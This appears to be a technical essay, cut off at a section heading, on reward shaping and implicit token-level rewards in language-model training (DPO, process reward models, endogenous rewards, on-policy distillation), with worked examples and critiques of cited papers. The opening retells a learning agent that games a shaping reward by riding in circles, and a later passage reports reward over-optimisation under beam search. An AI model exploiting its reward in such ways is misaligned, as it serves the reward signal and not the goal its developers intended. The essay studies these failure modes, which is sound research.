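Developers of reinforcement learning systems have long added intermediate rewards to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping, but these rewards can also teach unwanted behaviour. Klassen (2016) retells one example in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Developers training a program to ride a bicycle rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

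The cure is to give each state a number, the potential Φ, and to pay out only the change in potential. Riding away from the goal then costs as much as riding towards it earns, and a full circle earns nothing. For text, the new reward is

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ = 0 at the end of every response.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that this kind of shaping preserves optimal policies. Its setting has no KL penalty, but the proof also works with one. When the added terms are summed over a response, they cancel except for −Φ(x) at the prompt x and Φ at the end, which is zero. The total reward of every response to x therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(x). Lemma 2 of the DPO paper showed that such a prompt offset leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

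The backward calculation gives the same result and also shows what happens to the soft value. Suppose V′ = V − Φ holds at every prefix one token further on. It certainly holds at the ends, where all three terms are zero. Then

r′(s,a) + V′(s′) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − Φ(s).

The value of every option at s falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the choice probabilities don't change and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). The same argument then applies to each earlier state, back to the root.

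The converse is the part that matters for recovering rewards. Suppose two token rewards, r and r′, have the same optimal policy for the same β and reference model. Both satisfy the central equation, and the left-hand side is the same for both, so

r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s) = r′(s,a) + V′(s′) − V′(s).

Rearranging gives

r′(s,a) − r(s,a) = [V(s′) − V′(s′)] − [V(s) − V′(s)].

This is shaping with Φ = V − V′, and Φ is zero at the end of every sequence because V and V′ are both zero there. Two token rewards with the same policy therefore differ only by shaping.

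Ng and colleagues needed a stronger condition for their converse. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) describes it, shaping is the only additive change that preserves optimal policies whatever the rules by which one state leads to the next. In one known environment without a KL penalty, other changes can be harmless too. Without the penalty, the optimal policy in Example 2 simply answers Be, and it would go on doing so if f became even worse. With the penalty, a worse f lowers V after B and makes B less probable. The exact probabilities hold much more information than the identity of the best answer, and for this reason the converse holds here for a single fixed tree. (Skalse and colleagues work out the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies in a given task.)

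### Three rewards for one policy

Here are three token rewards for Example 2.

| Token | Log ratios | All reward on the last token | Extra credit for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.182 | 0 | 0.182 |
| B | −0.223 | 0 | 1.000 |
| c or d, after A | 0 | 0.182 | 0 |
| e, after B | 0.588 | 0.365 | −0.635 |
| f, after B | −1.609 | −1.833 | −2.833 |

Every column gives the four answers the same totals and has the same optimal policy, but the token scores differ. B's score is negative in one column, zero in the next and the highest in the last. In the last column, e, the token that completes the best answer, has a negative score. Setting Φ to −0.182 at A, 0.223 at B and zero at the root turns the first column into the second. These values of Φ are the soft values of the second column with their signs reversed.

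The log ratios are the member of this family whose soft value is zero at every prefix. Shaping with the optimal value as the potential would produce such a reward and would make learning easy, because no lookahead is needed (Klassen's slides). In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) use the corresponding fact for a policy without a separate reference model: the soft value is zero everywhere when the reward is β log π. Having zero soft value makes the log ratios convenient to compute and train with, but no more likely than the other columns to be the reward someone intended.

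A prompt offset is a special case of shaping. Setting Φ to −f(x) at the root and to zero elsewhere adds f(x) to the reward of every possible first token and leaves the rewards of later tokens unchanged.

At a later prefix, however, adding the same constant to every token's reward can change the optimal policy. If we add 1 to both e and f in the middle column, the odds between them stay at 9 to 1, but B now leads to better rewards, so the optimal policy chooses it with probability 0.644 instead of 0.4. To keep the policy, we also have to subtract 1 from the reward of B, the token before. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, similarly warn that for robots that learn from demonstrations, a constant that depends only on the current state is in general not shaping and may change the best policy.

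Adding the same constant to every token is also unsafe when answers differ in length, because a positive constant favours long answers and a negative one favours short answers. It does no harm in Example 2, where all four answers have two tokens. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a constant negative reward per token to make a value function track how much text is still to come.

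To leave the probabilities unchanged, Φ must also have the same value at every end, including where a response stops because it hits the length limit. We can set that value to zero without losing generality, because a common constant is another prompt offset. If Φ were 1 at the end of Be and zero at the other three ends, Be would gain a point that no other token offsets, and its probability would rise from 0.36 to 0.605.

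Example 2 has six token rewards, and Φ is free at the root, at A and at B. This leaves three independent quantities, which is also the number of independent differences between four whole responses. In any finite tree, the number of token rewards minus the number of free potentials is one less than the number of responses. Splitting the score over tokens therefore adds no information about the reward beyond the differences between whole responses.

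### One reward for each Q-function

Lemma 1 of *From r to Q* may seem to contradict this, since it states that each reward has exactly one optimal Q-function and each Q-function exactly one reward. The Q-function gives the value of choosing a at s and acting optimally afterwards. In the form that Rafailov and colleagues use, it includes the reference model's log-probability:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V(s′)

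The backward calculation produces Q from r. To recover r from Q, we compute V(s) = β log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/β) at every prefix, then subtract V(s′) and the reference term from Q(s,a). The lemma is correct, and its proof requires the prefixes to form a tree. If a text could loop back to an earlier state, the backward calculation would have no last step to start from.

But many Q-functions give the same policy. The probabilities satisfy β log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), so raising Q by the same amount for every token at a prefix raises V equally and leaves the policy unchanged. In the first column of the table, Q after B is −0.105 for e and −2.303 for f. In the middle column, both values are lower by 0.223, at −0.329 and −2.526. Both pairs give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The lemma's one-to-one match between rewards and Q-functions therefore does not extend to policies.

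An older paper, *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization*, shows how shaping relates to shifts in Q in ordinary Q-learning, a method that updates estimates of Q from experience. It compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates. Given the same experiences, the two make identical updates, so their estimates always differ by exactly Φ(s).

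Rafailov and colleagues note that adding a constant to all the logits, the raw scores from which a language model computes its token probabilities, changes Q and the reward but not the policy. Dai and colleagues observe that infinitely many Q-functions give the same text probabilities, and choose one by fixing its value at the end-of-text token. The ambiguity disappears if the reward is known beforehand. *ShiQ* (2025), for instance, trains the logits to fit a given reward, and its loss has a single minimum in the logits. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) also uses logits directly as Q-values when training models to reason.

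The best-known claim of _From r to Q*_ is in its subtitle, which says that a language model is "secretly a Q-function". *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) restates this as the proposition that a language model is an optimal soft Q-function under some reward. As with whole responses, this is true of any policy, so it gives no information about the reward used in training.

### The salary example

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues also give evidence from a trained model. They again used Pythia 2.8B and Reddit summaries, with the fine-tuned model as the reference. In one post, a job applicant named a salary range of $38,000 to $45,000 at an interview and was offered $38,000. A correct summary mentions the 38k offer, the lack of leverage and the "great entry level position". The researchers made a copy of this summary with two errors, changing the offer to 250k and the job to a management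 position.

Rafailov and colleagues coloured every token of both summaries by its value of β log (π/π_ref). In the altered summary, "250k" and "management position" stood out, while the other tokens had about the same values in both summaries. They take this as a sign that the model can do credit assignment, that is, trace a judgement about a whole answer back to the parts responsible. They find it especially promising that the second error stood out even though the text already contained the first. An appendix has two more cases, with "busted knee" inserted into the summary of a runner's post and "iPhone" into one about video cameras.

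The evidence consists of three edited summaries, and the researchers call the result qualitative and ask for larger studies. They report no error rate and no comparison with another way of finding mistakes. They also cite DPO models' good results on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, but that task tests whether models can classify complete answers, not whether they can find mistakes within them. A stronger test would insert errors into many summaries and count how often the wrong tokens receive the lowest scores.

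Even a perfect result in such a test would not show that the model had recovered a reward for each token. The judges behind the training data compared whole summaries. Suppose their reward attaches entirely to the end of the text, with nothing for "250k" when it appears and a heavy charge at the last token. The optimal policy would be the same and so would every colour. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any token-level reward, but Theorem 1, on which this rests, is about classes of equivalent rewards, and all the columns in the table above belong to one class. Comparisons between complete responses to one prompt can't separate them, since shaping adds the same amount to both sides. (Some other kinds of evidence can, and so can an assumption about where rewards fall.)

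A finite set of compared pairs can also leave token scores undetermined. If judges in Example 2 compare only Be with Ac, a policy that gives Ac, Ad, Be and Bf probabilities of 0.25, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.30 fits their choices as well as the original policy does. But its log ratio for B is 0.182 instead of −0.223, and its log ratio for e is zero. More comparisons would remove this ambiguity but not the shaping freedom.

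### The case for the advantage

One defence of token scores is that nobody needs the judges' own token rewards, because the advantage is meaningful in itself. This defence has considerable merit. Shaping adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward and subtracts the same amount from V(s′) − V(s), so the advantage is the same for every reward in the class. It is identified given β and the reference model, and the advantage of B is −0.223 in all three columns of the table.

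The advantage also fits the salary example well. Just before "250k", the summary can still turn out fine. Once the number is there, every continuation contains a false statement, so the soft value drops, even if the judges score only the finished summary. The advantage records this drop at the token where it happens. For finding where an answer went wrong, this may well be more useful than the original reward, which might assign the whole penalty to a full stop.

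However, the advantage depends on β and the reference model, and changing either can change its sign. If we keep the last-token rewards of Example 2 but train with β = 0.1 instead of 1, steering towards e is penalized less, and the advantage of B is 0.041. If we instead keep β at 1 but start from a reference model that already writes e nine times in ten after B, the advantage of B is 0.044. Each answer's reward is the same in both cases as in Example 2. A negative score for B therefore means that B is a poor choice for a policy kept this close to this reference model, not that B is a bad way to start in general.

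Some uses of a preference-trained model don't require knowing its token rewards. Beam search, for example, keeps several partial texts and extends the most promising ones. Rafailov and colleagues show that ranking partial texts by their probability under the optimal policy is the same as ranking them by the sum of the reward so far, β times the reference model's log-probability, and the soft value of what can follow. Shaping doesn't change the ranking, since it adds Φ(s) to the reward so far and subtracts it from the soft value. In Example 2, a program that always takes the more likely next token chooses A and ends with an answer of probability 0.30, while one that keeps two partial texts finds Be, which has probability 0.36.

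Searching with five beams instead of one raised the DPO models' win rates by 10 to 15% on 256 held-out Reddit posts, with GPT-4 comparing their summaries to the preferred ones in the dataset. With more than five beams, the summaries became far too long and win rates fell. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as over-optimisation of the learned reward. A 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model trained with an ordinary reinforcement learning method showed a similar pattern, but its gains stopped after two beams.

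The equations above also assume that the policy writes every token after the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues suggest applying DPO to multi-turn conversations and to agents that browse the web, where some of the text comes from a user or a website. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that when the next state is partly random, the equation linking total reward to log-probabilities has an extra term, which is the difference between the soft value of the state that followed and the value expected beforehand. This term averages to zero, but it may not cancel when two conversations are compared. If a judge prefers a conversation because a search happened to return the right page, DPO will attribute some of that luck to the tokens the model chose.

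## Token rewards fixed by assumption: outcome-trained process rewards and raw logits

Comparisons between complete responses don't determine how reward is divided among tokens (the shaping freedom), so assigning a definite reward to each token requires an added assumption. One common assumption puts all the reward at the end of the response, which fairly describes some tasks, such as mathematics problems with a checkable answer. Another treats the logits of a single language model, the raw scores behind its probabilities, as values whose absolute level is meaningful, which is much harder to defend.

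### Scoring unfinished solutions

A solution to a mathematics problem may take many steps, and developers would like to know which step went wrong. An outcome reward model scores only the finished solution, while a process reward model scores every step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design in which a network takes the problem and the solution up to a given step and outputs a number, which the logistic function turns into a probability that the step is correct. Training such a network requires a label for every step. Human labellers provided these labels for the PRM800K dataset. Other projects estimate them by having a model finish the solution several times from each step and checking the answers.

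That is expensive. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, count 80 extra completions for one ten-step solution with eight completions per step. They propose to do without step labels. They train a language model so that its implicit reward for a complete solution, β log (π/π_ref), fits the label for the final answer. The score of an unfinished solution s is then the same sum of log ratios, stopped at that point. Call this partial sum q(s). Their main proposition is

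q(s) = β log E[ exp(r̂(x,y)/β) ],

where r̂ is the implicit reward and the average runs over completions of s by the reference model.

Yuan and colleagues prove this by induction from the last token, but a shorter proof works. The quantity exp(r̂/β) is the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which is the ratio for s times the ratio for the completion. The ratio for s is the same for all completions, so it factors out of the average. The average of the completion ratio is the sum of π_ref × (π/π_ref) over all completions, which is the sum of π and so equals 1. The full average therefore equals the ratio for s, and β times its logarithm is q(s). The score of B in Example 2, −0.223, came from such an average.

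The proof does not depend on training, so the proposition holds for any two language models, even two with random weights. It guarantees that the scores of unfinished solutions are consistent with the same model's scores of finished ones. Only experiments can show whether the scores of finished solutions track correctness.

Yuan and colleagues call q an exact expectation of the outcome reward, but it is an exponential average, which gives extra weight to the best completions. They show that q lies between the plain average and the maximum. After B, the average is −0.734, q is −0.223 and the maximum is 0.365. They argue that existing step labels are biased, because counting a step as good if any completion succeeds overrates it, and using the share of successful completions underrates it when the model doing the completing is weak. A value between the two could be more accurate than both,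 but it could also be less accurate than one of them.

### Reward only at the end

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write an outcome-level reward as a token reward that is zero until the last token, which receives the whole score. This assumption gives the partial sums a definite meaning. The log ratio of each token equals r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s), and r is now zero everywhere but at the end. Adding up the log ratios from the prompt x to an unfinished text s gives

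q(s) = V(s) − V(x).

The partial sum is therefore the change in soft value since the prompt. For a complete response, it is r(x,y) − V(x).

The end-only assumption removes all the shaping freedom except one number for the whole tree. If two end-only rewards have the same optimal policy, they can differ only by shaping, and the difference must be zero on every token except the last. The potential Φ must then have the same value at every unfinished text as at the prompt. The remaining free number is the prompt offset, which adds the same amount to the last token of every response. If all four answers in Example 2 earn 5 points more, V rises by 5 at the root, at A and at B, and all the partial sums stay the same.

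For a mathematics problem, the assumption is true by construction if the developers check only the final answer. It would be false if a teacher also gave marks for method. Even when the assumption is true, the log ratio of a step differs from the reward of that step, which is zero for every step but the last. Yuan and colleagues define a process reward as the change in q, so their process reward is the advantage.

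### Labels with a fixed zero point

DPO requires a right and a wrong solution to the same problem. Yuan and colleagues also train with a cross-entropy loss, which can use each solution on its own. This loss treats σ(r̂(x,y)) as the probability that the solution is correct, and training maximizes the probability of the recorded labels. A reward of zero therefore means the solution is equally likely to be right or wrong, and a solution that is 90% likely to be right should have a reward of log 9, about 2.197.

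But the implicit reward already has a zero point, because its partition function, the average of exp(r̂/β) weighted by the reference model, is 1. On an easy problem where every answer is right, every score should be positive. That is impossible, because every exponential would then be above 1, and so would their weighted average.

The size of the conflict depends on how often the reference model is right. If it solves a problem with probability p, the trained policy can at best drop all the wrong answers and multiply the probability of each right one by 1/p. Every right answer then scores β log(1/p). The table shows this score for β = 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues use.

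| Reference model's accuracy on the problem | Score of a right answer | Implied probability that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.003 | 50.1% |
| 50% | 0.035 | 50.9% |
| 10% | 0.115 | 52.9% |
| 1% | 0.230 | 55.7% |

This policy separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but the probabilities it implies are barely better than chance. Right answers also score higher on harder problems, because the policy has moved further from the reference model on those problems. The network that Zheng and colleagues describe doesn't have this limit, because it can output any number for any answer.

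The constraint applies to all possible responses, not only those in the training data. Eight sampled solutions have a tiny combined probability, so a network could give all eight a high score, but it couldn't do this for most new samples. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction exp(−a/β) of the reference model's responses can score a or more. With β = 0.05, at most 13.5% can score 0.1 or more, and fewer than 1 in 20,000 can score 0.5 or more. Negative scores have no such limit, so nearly all answers to a hard problem can score far below zero.

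One remedy would be to learn a separate number for each prompt and add it to r̂ inside the logistic function. DPO doesn't need this, because the number cancels within a pair.

### Results on MATH

The method works well for choosing between solutions. Yuan and colleagues took 33,000 mathematics problems, sampled eight solutions to each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and checked the answers. The scoring models started from the same Llama model and also used it as the reference. Each scoring model was tested on 500 problems from MATH, a standard test. Three separate models wrote up to 64 solutions per problem, and the scoring model picked one. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the solution picked from 64 candidates was correct, and the last column gives the average of the results for 4, 16 and 64 candidates.

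| Scoring model | Mistral-7B writes | Llama-8B writes | Llama-70B writes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one solution) | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | – |
| Math-Shepherd, retrained on the same data | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 47.8 |
| Implicit, DPO | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 50.4 |
| Implicit, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 | 48.4 |
| Implicit, KTO | 18.6 | 50.8 | 67.2 | 45.7 |
| Llama-8B's own log-probabilities, no training | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 | 45.8 |

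Math-Shepherd, which estimates step labels from sampled completions, took 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version. The best ready-made reward models in the comparison averaged 49.1. DPO on outcome labels alone beat every other scoring model, and cross-entropy came close to the best of the others. Cross-entropy training improved the choice of solutions even when each training problem had only one solution, so that the data contained no comparisons within a problem.

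Keeping equal numbers of right and wrong solutions for each problem raised the cross-entropy average from 48.4 to 49.0, while balancing only the dataset as a whole lowered it to 47.8. The normalization conflict might explain this, since a balanced problem doesn't require scores that are all positive or all negative. But the differences are small, and Yuan and colleagues favour another explanation, ordinary class imbalance, which would have a similar effect.

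They rate each solution by its lowest step score instead of its total, which also affects which solution they pick. In Example 2, with each token as a step, the lowest scores are 0 for Ac and Ad, −0.223 for Be and −1.609 for Bf. The rule would choose Ac or Ad, although Be has the highest implicit reward. A different token reward from the same shaping class could change the choice. The advantages are identified, so the rule is well defined, but it does not choose the response with the best outcome score.

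They also combined the scores with majority voting, by pooling the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and choosing the answer with the highest pooled score. Cross-entropy did best in this test. If pooling means adding, the prompt offset no longer cancels. Suppose two solutions reach one answer and score −0.2 each, and a third reaches another answer and scores −0.3. The second answer wins, by −0.3 to −0.4. Adding 1 to all three scores makes the first answer win, by 1.6 to 0.7.

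When Yuan and colleagues left out the reference model and ranked solutions by log π from the DPO model alone, accuracy with 64 candidates went from 28.8% to 27.8% for Mistral, from 57.0% to 57.6% for the smaller Llama and from 72.2% to 73.2% for the larger one. They reason that a constant log π_ref cancels out of comparisons. But a real reference model gives different solutions different probabilities, so the scores with and without it are different rewards. Both select solutions about equally well, so success at this task is weak evidence that either is the reward behind the labels.

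The other result is how well the scoring models solve the problems themselves. Llama-8B solves 45.2% of them. After training as a scoring model, it solves 25.8% with DPO and 28.6% with cross-entropy, but 46.6% with KTO, the weakest scorer. Each trained policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, but that reward is positive on average over the policy's own responses, whether or not they are right. If the DPO model's sampled solutions are about as accurate as its tested ones, about three quarters of them are wrong, yet their average score is positive. Training on a few solutions per problem evidently left many bad responses with high scores, as the theory of finite preference data allows. The three models that wrote the candidates seldom produce those responses, so the scores still help to choose among the candidates.

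### Extra step labels

Yuan and colleagues then trained their DPO scoring model further on Math-Shepherd's step labels, but this didn't improve its average over the nine conditions, which was 50.4 before and 50.1 after. (The paper prints 49.3 and 49.2, which do not match its individual results.) They warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because these labels are noisy and the training method may not suit them.

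Math-Shepherd derives its labels from whether completions reach the right answer, so they carry the same kind of information as outcome labels. With enough outcome data, the differences between whole responses already determine every log ratio, so these labels would add nothing. Labels from a person who judges whether each step is valid could still add information.

Step labels also conflict with normalization at every step. The reference-weighted average of exp(score/β) over all possible next steps is 1, so a step that the reference model nearly always gets right can't score much above zero. As written, the loss formula also contains the absolute value of the step score, so a positive label would push a negative score further down. If the code follows the formula, we can learn little about step labels from the null result.

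### Rewards that change during training

Yuan and colleagues train a scoring model once, whereas PRIME (Cui and colleagues, 2025) keeps training it alongside the policy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) summarises the procedure. The policy generates several solutions to each problem, the outcome labels are used to update the scoring model by cross-entropy, and the policy then learns from both the token scores and the outcomes. PRIME compares each solution's score with the average score of the other solutions to the same problem. This removes any constant that all the scores share, so the normalization conflict matters less for training the policy than for interpreting the scores as probabilities.

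Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, adapt the idea to agents, which are language models that act in an environment over many turns. Their method, iStar, trains the scoring model by DPO on pairs of complete attempts at a task. Each step consists of a passage of reasoning and the action that follows, and it gets a single score, β times the log ratio for the whole step. The reference model is the latest snapshot of the agent's policy.

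They compared several rewards in two environments. WebShop is a simulated online shop in which the agent must find and buy a specified item, and VisualSokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. Each figure is a success rate in percent from a single training run.

| Reward | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| Outcome and the puzzle's own step rewards | – | 87.5 |
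| Outcome and implicit rewards per token | 82.0 | 89.1 |
| Outcome and implicit rewards per step | 89.1 | 93.0 |

A step's log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios, so the token-level and step-level rewards give each attempt the same total. Neither is closer to a true reward. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference in performance to noise, since very fine-grained rewards make learning erratic over long attempts. Over three runs in WebShop, iStar averaged 86.5 (spread 2.8) and PRIME averaged 81.5 (spread 1.8), but the size of the gap is uncertain, and PRIME also uses a different loss.

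The puzzle's own step rewards, the closest thing here to a known true reward, helped less than the implicit ones. One would expect this if the implicit scores approximate advantages. The advantage drops as soon as a move pushes a box into a corner, but the small fixed penalty for each move does not reflect that mistake.

Because the reference model changes with every update, the same action can have a different score later in training. Liu and colleagues plot the average step reward over time and take its early rise as a sign that the agent is learning good local moves. But if the attempts come from the snapshot that serves as the reference, the average log ratio per step is minus a KL divergence, so it can never be positive. A rise towards zero then means that the scoring model and the policy assign more similar probabilities, which could happen whether or not the moves are good.

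They also tested iStar in SOTOPIA, where the agent pursues a social goal by talking to another language model. They report improvements of 14% and 48% over the best baseline on hard scenarios, but the scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16 on a ten-point scale, which are increases of 1.8% and 7.2%. The other speaker's replies are partly random, so the agent's step scores may partly reflect luck.

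### A reward from one model's logits

All these methods compare two models. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) claims that one is enough and that every language model trained to predict text already contains a reward, which it calls the endogenous reward. *LC-ERD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which builds on this reward, treats the model's logits as a Q-function and works backwards to derive the reward.

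The derivation takes three lines. Let Q(s,a) be the logit of token a after text s. A language model turns logits into probabilities by

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), with V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)).

If Q really is a soft Q-function, it equals the reward of the token plus the soft value of the text that results:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′).

Solving for the reward and replacing Q(s,a) by log π(a|s) + V(s) gives

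r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′).

Chen and colleagues give a version that also includes a temperature and a discount factor, both equal to 1 here. V is again zero at the end of a response. The intermediate V terms cancel in the sum, so the total reward for a response is log π(y|x) + V(x).

The argument for reading logits this way is that training a model to predict text has the same solutions as a standard method of inverse reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues point out that both maximise the same expression, the log-probability of the next token, which is Q(s,a) − V(s). But adding the same number to every logit after s leaves this expression unchanged, as with any Q-function, so a trained model's logits are only one of infinitely many solutions.

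Example 2 shows how this affects the reward. In the first column below, the logits equal the log-probabilities, so V is zero everywhere. In the second, both logits after B are higher by 2.

| Token | Logits equal to log-probabilities | Logits after B raised by 2 | Smallest sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.511 | −0.511 | 0.305 |
| B | −0.916 | −2.916 | −0.305 |
| c or d, after A | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0.153 |
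| e, after B | −0.105 | 1.895 | 0.946 |
| f, after B | −2.303 | −0.303 | −1.251 |

Each text has the same probability under both models in the first two columns. But the reward of e is slightly negative in one column and large and positive in the other, where the reward of B is lower by 2 to compensate. This is shaping with Φ = −2 at B. A shift at the root would also change the total, by the same amount for every answer.

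Real networks have this freedom too. A transformer computes each logit as the dot product of a vector for the text so far and a vector for the token. Adding the same vector to every token vector in the output layer shifts all logits after a given text by the same amount, which depends on the text. If the network uses a separate table of vectors for its input, this changes no probabilities but changes nearly every endogenous token reward. End-only implicit rewards don't have this problem, because the probabilities determine them.

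### The claim of uniqueness

Chen and colleagues accept that rewards with the same optimal policy differ by shaping, but claim that this ambiguity doesn't apply to language models. They argue that the final layer has to normalise its output at every step, which fixes the potential and makes the endogenous reward the "unique minimal-norm reward" that fits the data.

Normalisation can't do this, because it works equally well whatever constant is added to all the logits. The same follows from the paper's own gradient formula, in which the gradient for each logit is proportional to the model's probability for that token minus the token's frequency in the data. These differences sum to 1 − 1 = 0 over the vocabulary, so training never pushes the common level of the logits up or down. That level depends on the random starting weights, the shape of the network and the optimiser's settings.

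For a given norm, there is a unique smallest reward. The last column of the table gives it for Example 2, with the norm taken as the sum of the squares of the six token rewards. This sum is 7.37, 13.41 and 2.69 in the three columns. The logits would produce the last column only if V were 1.662 at the root, 0.846 after A and 1.051 after B, and nothing in training makes V take these values. A norm that weights each token by how often it occurs would also give a different smallest reward. Choosing the smallest reward is a legitimate convention, but the endogenous formula doesn't implement it.

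The method Chen and colleagues go on to use avoids much of the problem. They add a shaping term whose potential includes V, and the V terms cancel, leaving the log-probability of the token plus a term for the change in distance between the current policy and a consensus of successful solutions. The consensus comes from solutions that pass a check of the final answer, so the method has some information from outside the model. As their appendix acknowledges, shaping with a fixed potential cannot change the optimal policy. The correction can therefore speed up learning but can't by itself turn a reward for likely text into a reward for sound reasoning.

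The LC-ERD experiments include a version of the endogenous reward as a baseline. This baseline raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on MATH from 46.2% to 53.9%, compared with 58.4% for a process reward model and 65.2% for LC-ERD. LC-ERD also scored 91.2 on "logic consistency", compared with 62.4 for the endogenous baseline. But this score measures agreement with the same consensus that LC-ERD trains towards, so it favours LC-ERD by design.

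### Training a model on its own reward

These improvements are puzzling because training on the endogenous reward under its own objective would leave the model unchanged. By construction, the model is already optimal for this reward when training also rewards entropy, a measure of the policy's randomness. For whole responses, the objective is the average of the old model's log π(y|x) under the new policy, plus the new policy's entropy. This sum equals minus the KL divergence from the new policy to the old model, so it is highest when the two are identical.

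Any change must therefore come from training under a different objective. Without the entropy term, the best policy for Example 2 always answers Be, the most probable answer. With a KL penalty towards the original model and β = 1, the optimal policy squares the old probabilities and rescales them to about 0.29, 0.29, 0.42 and 0.005 for Ac, Ad, Be and Bf. Both objectives shift probability towards the likelier answers. This helps where a model's most probable answer tends to be right, as it often is in mathematics, but it adds no new information about which answers are right.

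Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, found a drawback of this in creative writing. Their reward is the plain log-probability of each token, without the V terms, so shifts in the logits don't change it. Under this reward, a policy drifts towards safe, formulaic text with little variety, which they call triviality bias. They explain it using the case of a single token, where the average of log π is highest when the policy always picks the most probable token.

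Their remedy, TCER, adds a second term, the log ratio between a model fine-tuned on good writing and the same model before fine-tuning. A weight shrinks this term for tokens to which the fine-tuned model assigns very high probability. So the method again uses a reference model and something close to the implicit reward.

In their main test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on writing samples and then trained it further with each reward. On LongBench-Write, a test of writing long texts, the model scored 83.1 after fine-tuning, 84.5 with the plain endogenous reward and 86.3 with TCER. The bias shows more clearly in a second model, DeepWriter-8B, where the plain reward lowered the score for literature and arts from 70.6 to 69.6, while TCER raised it to 74.2. Other language models judged the texts, so these scores may partly reflect those models' preferences. On six mathematics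 tests with checkable answers, a Qwen model averaged 44.1 after fine-tuning, 48.9 with the plain reward and 50.2 with TCER. Most of the gain in mathematics came from the plain reward, which fits the view that making likely answers more likely helps most where there is one right answer.

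## Reward scale and the KL coefficient in on-policy distillation

The optimal policy depends only on r/β, so multiplying every reward and β by the same positive number c leaves the policy unchanged. The objective J becomes c times as large, but the same policy still maximizes it. In Example 1, rewards of (0, 6.93, 13.86) with β = 10 give the same policy, (0.25, 0.25, 0.50), as rewards of (0, 0.693, 1.386) with β = 1. Two models therefore determine r/β, up to the prompt offset, but not the scale of r.

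Computing an implicit reward requires a value of β. A wrong value multiplies all the scores by the same factor, which doesn't change how they rank answers. It matters when someone trains another model on the scores, because the strength of the reward relative to the KL penalty then affects the result. Developers have had to choose that strength in on-policy distillation.

### Distillation as training on a reward

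Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In its older form, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses, and training compares the two models' probabilities for each token. This corrects the student in the contexts that its own writing produces. Training minimizes KL(π ‖ π_T), where π is the student and π_T is the teacher.

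Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, rewrite this goal by adding and subtracting the log-probability of a third model, π_ref:

−KL(π ‖ π_T) = E[ log (π_T(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) ] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over the student's responses. The right-hand side is the objective J with β = 1 and the teacher's log ratio as the reward. Imitating the teacher is therefore the same as training on the teacher's implicit reward, with equal weight on reward and penalty. The third model can be any model, since it cancels. Yang and colleagues then give the reward a weight of its own, λ, in a method they call Generalized On-Policy Distillation:

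λ E[ log (π_T(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) ] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here λ plays the part of 1/β. The general formula for the optimum, with λ log (π_T/π_ref) in place of r/β, gives

π_λ(y|x) = π_T(y|x)^λ π_ref(y|x)^(1−λ) / Z_λ(x), with Z_λ(x) = Σ_y π_T(y|x)^λ π_ref(y|x)^(1−λ).

The paper's formula for the optimum leaves out Z_λ(x). This constant equals 1 at λ = 0, where the student matches the reference model, and at λ = 1, where it matches the teacher. If the reference model and the teacher differ on the prompt, Z_λ(x) is below 1 for λ between 0 and 1 and above 1 for λ greater than 1.

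Take the optimal policy of Example 1 as the teacher and set λ = 2. The three products are 0.125, 0.25 and 1, which add up to 1.375. Dividing by this sum gives (0.091, 0.182, 0.727), the same policy that the true rewards give at β = 0.5. Doubling λ has the same effect as halving β. (The usual training algorithm credits each token only with its own log ratio, so it normalises token by token, which in general gives a different policy unless λ is 0 or 1.)

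### Students that go past their teachers

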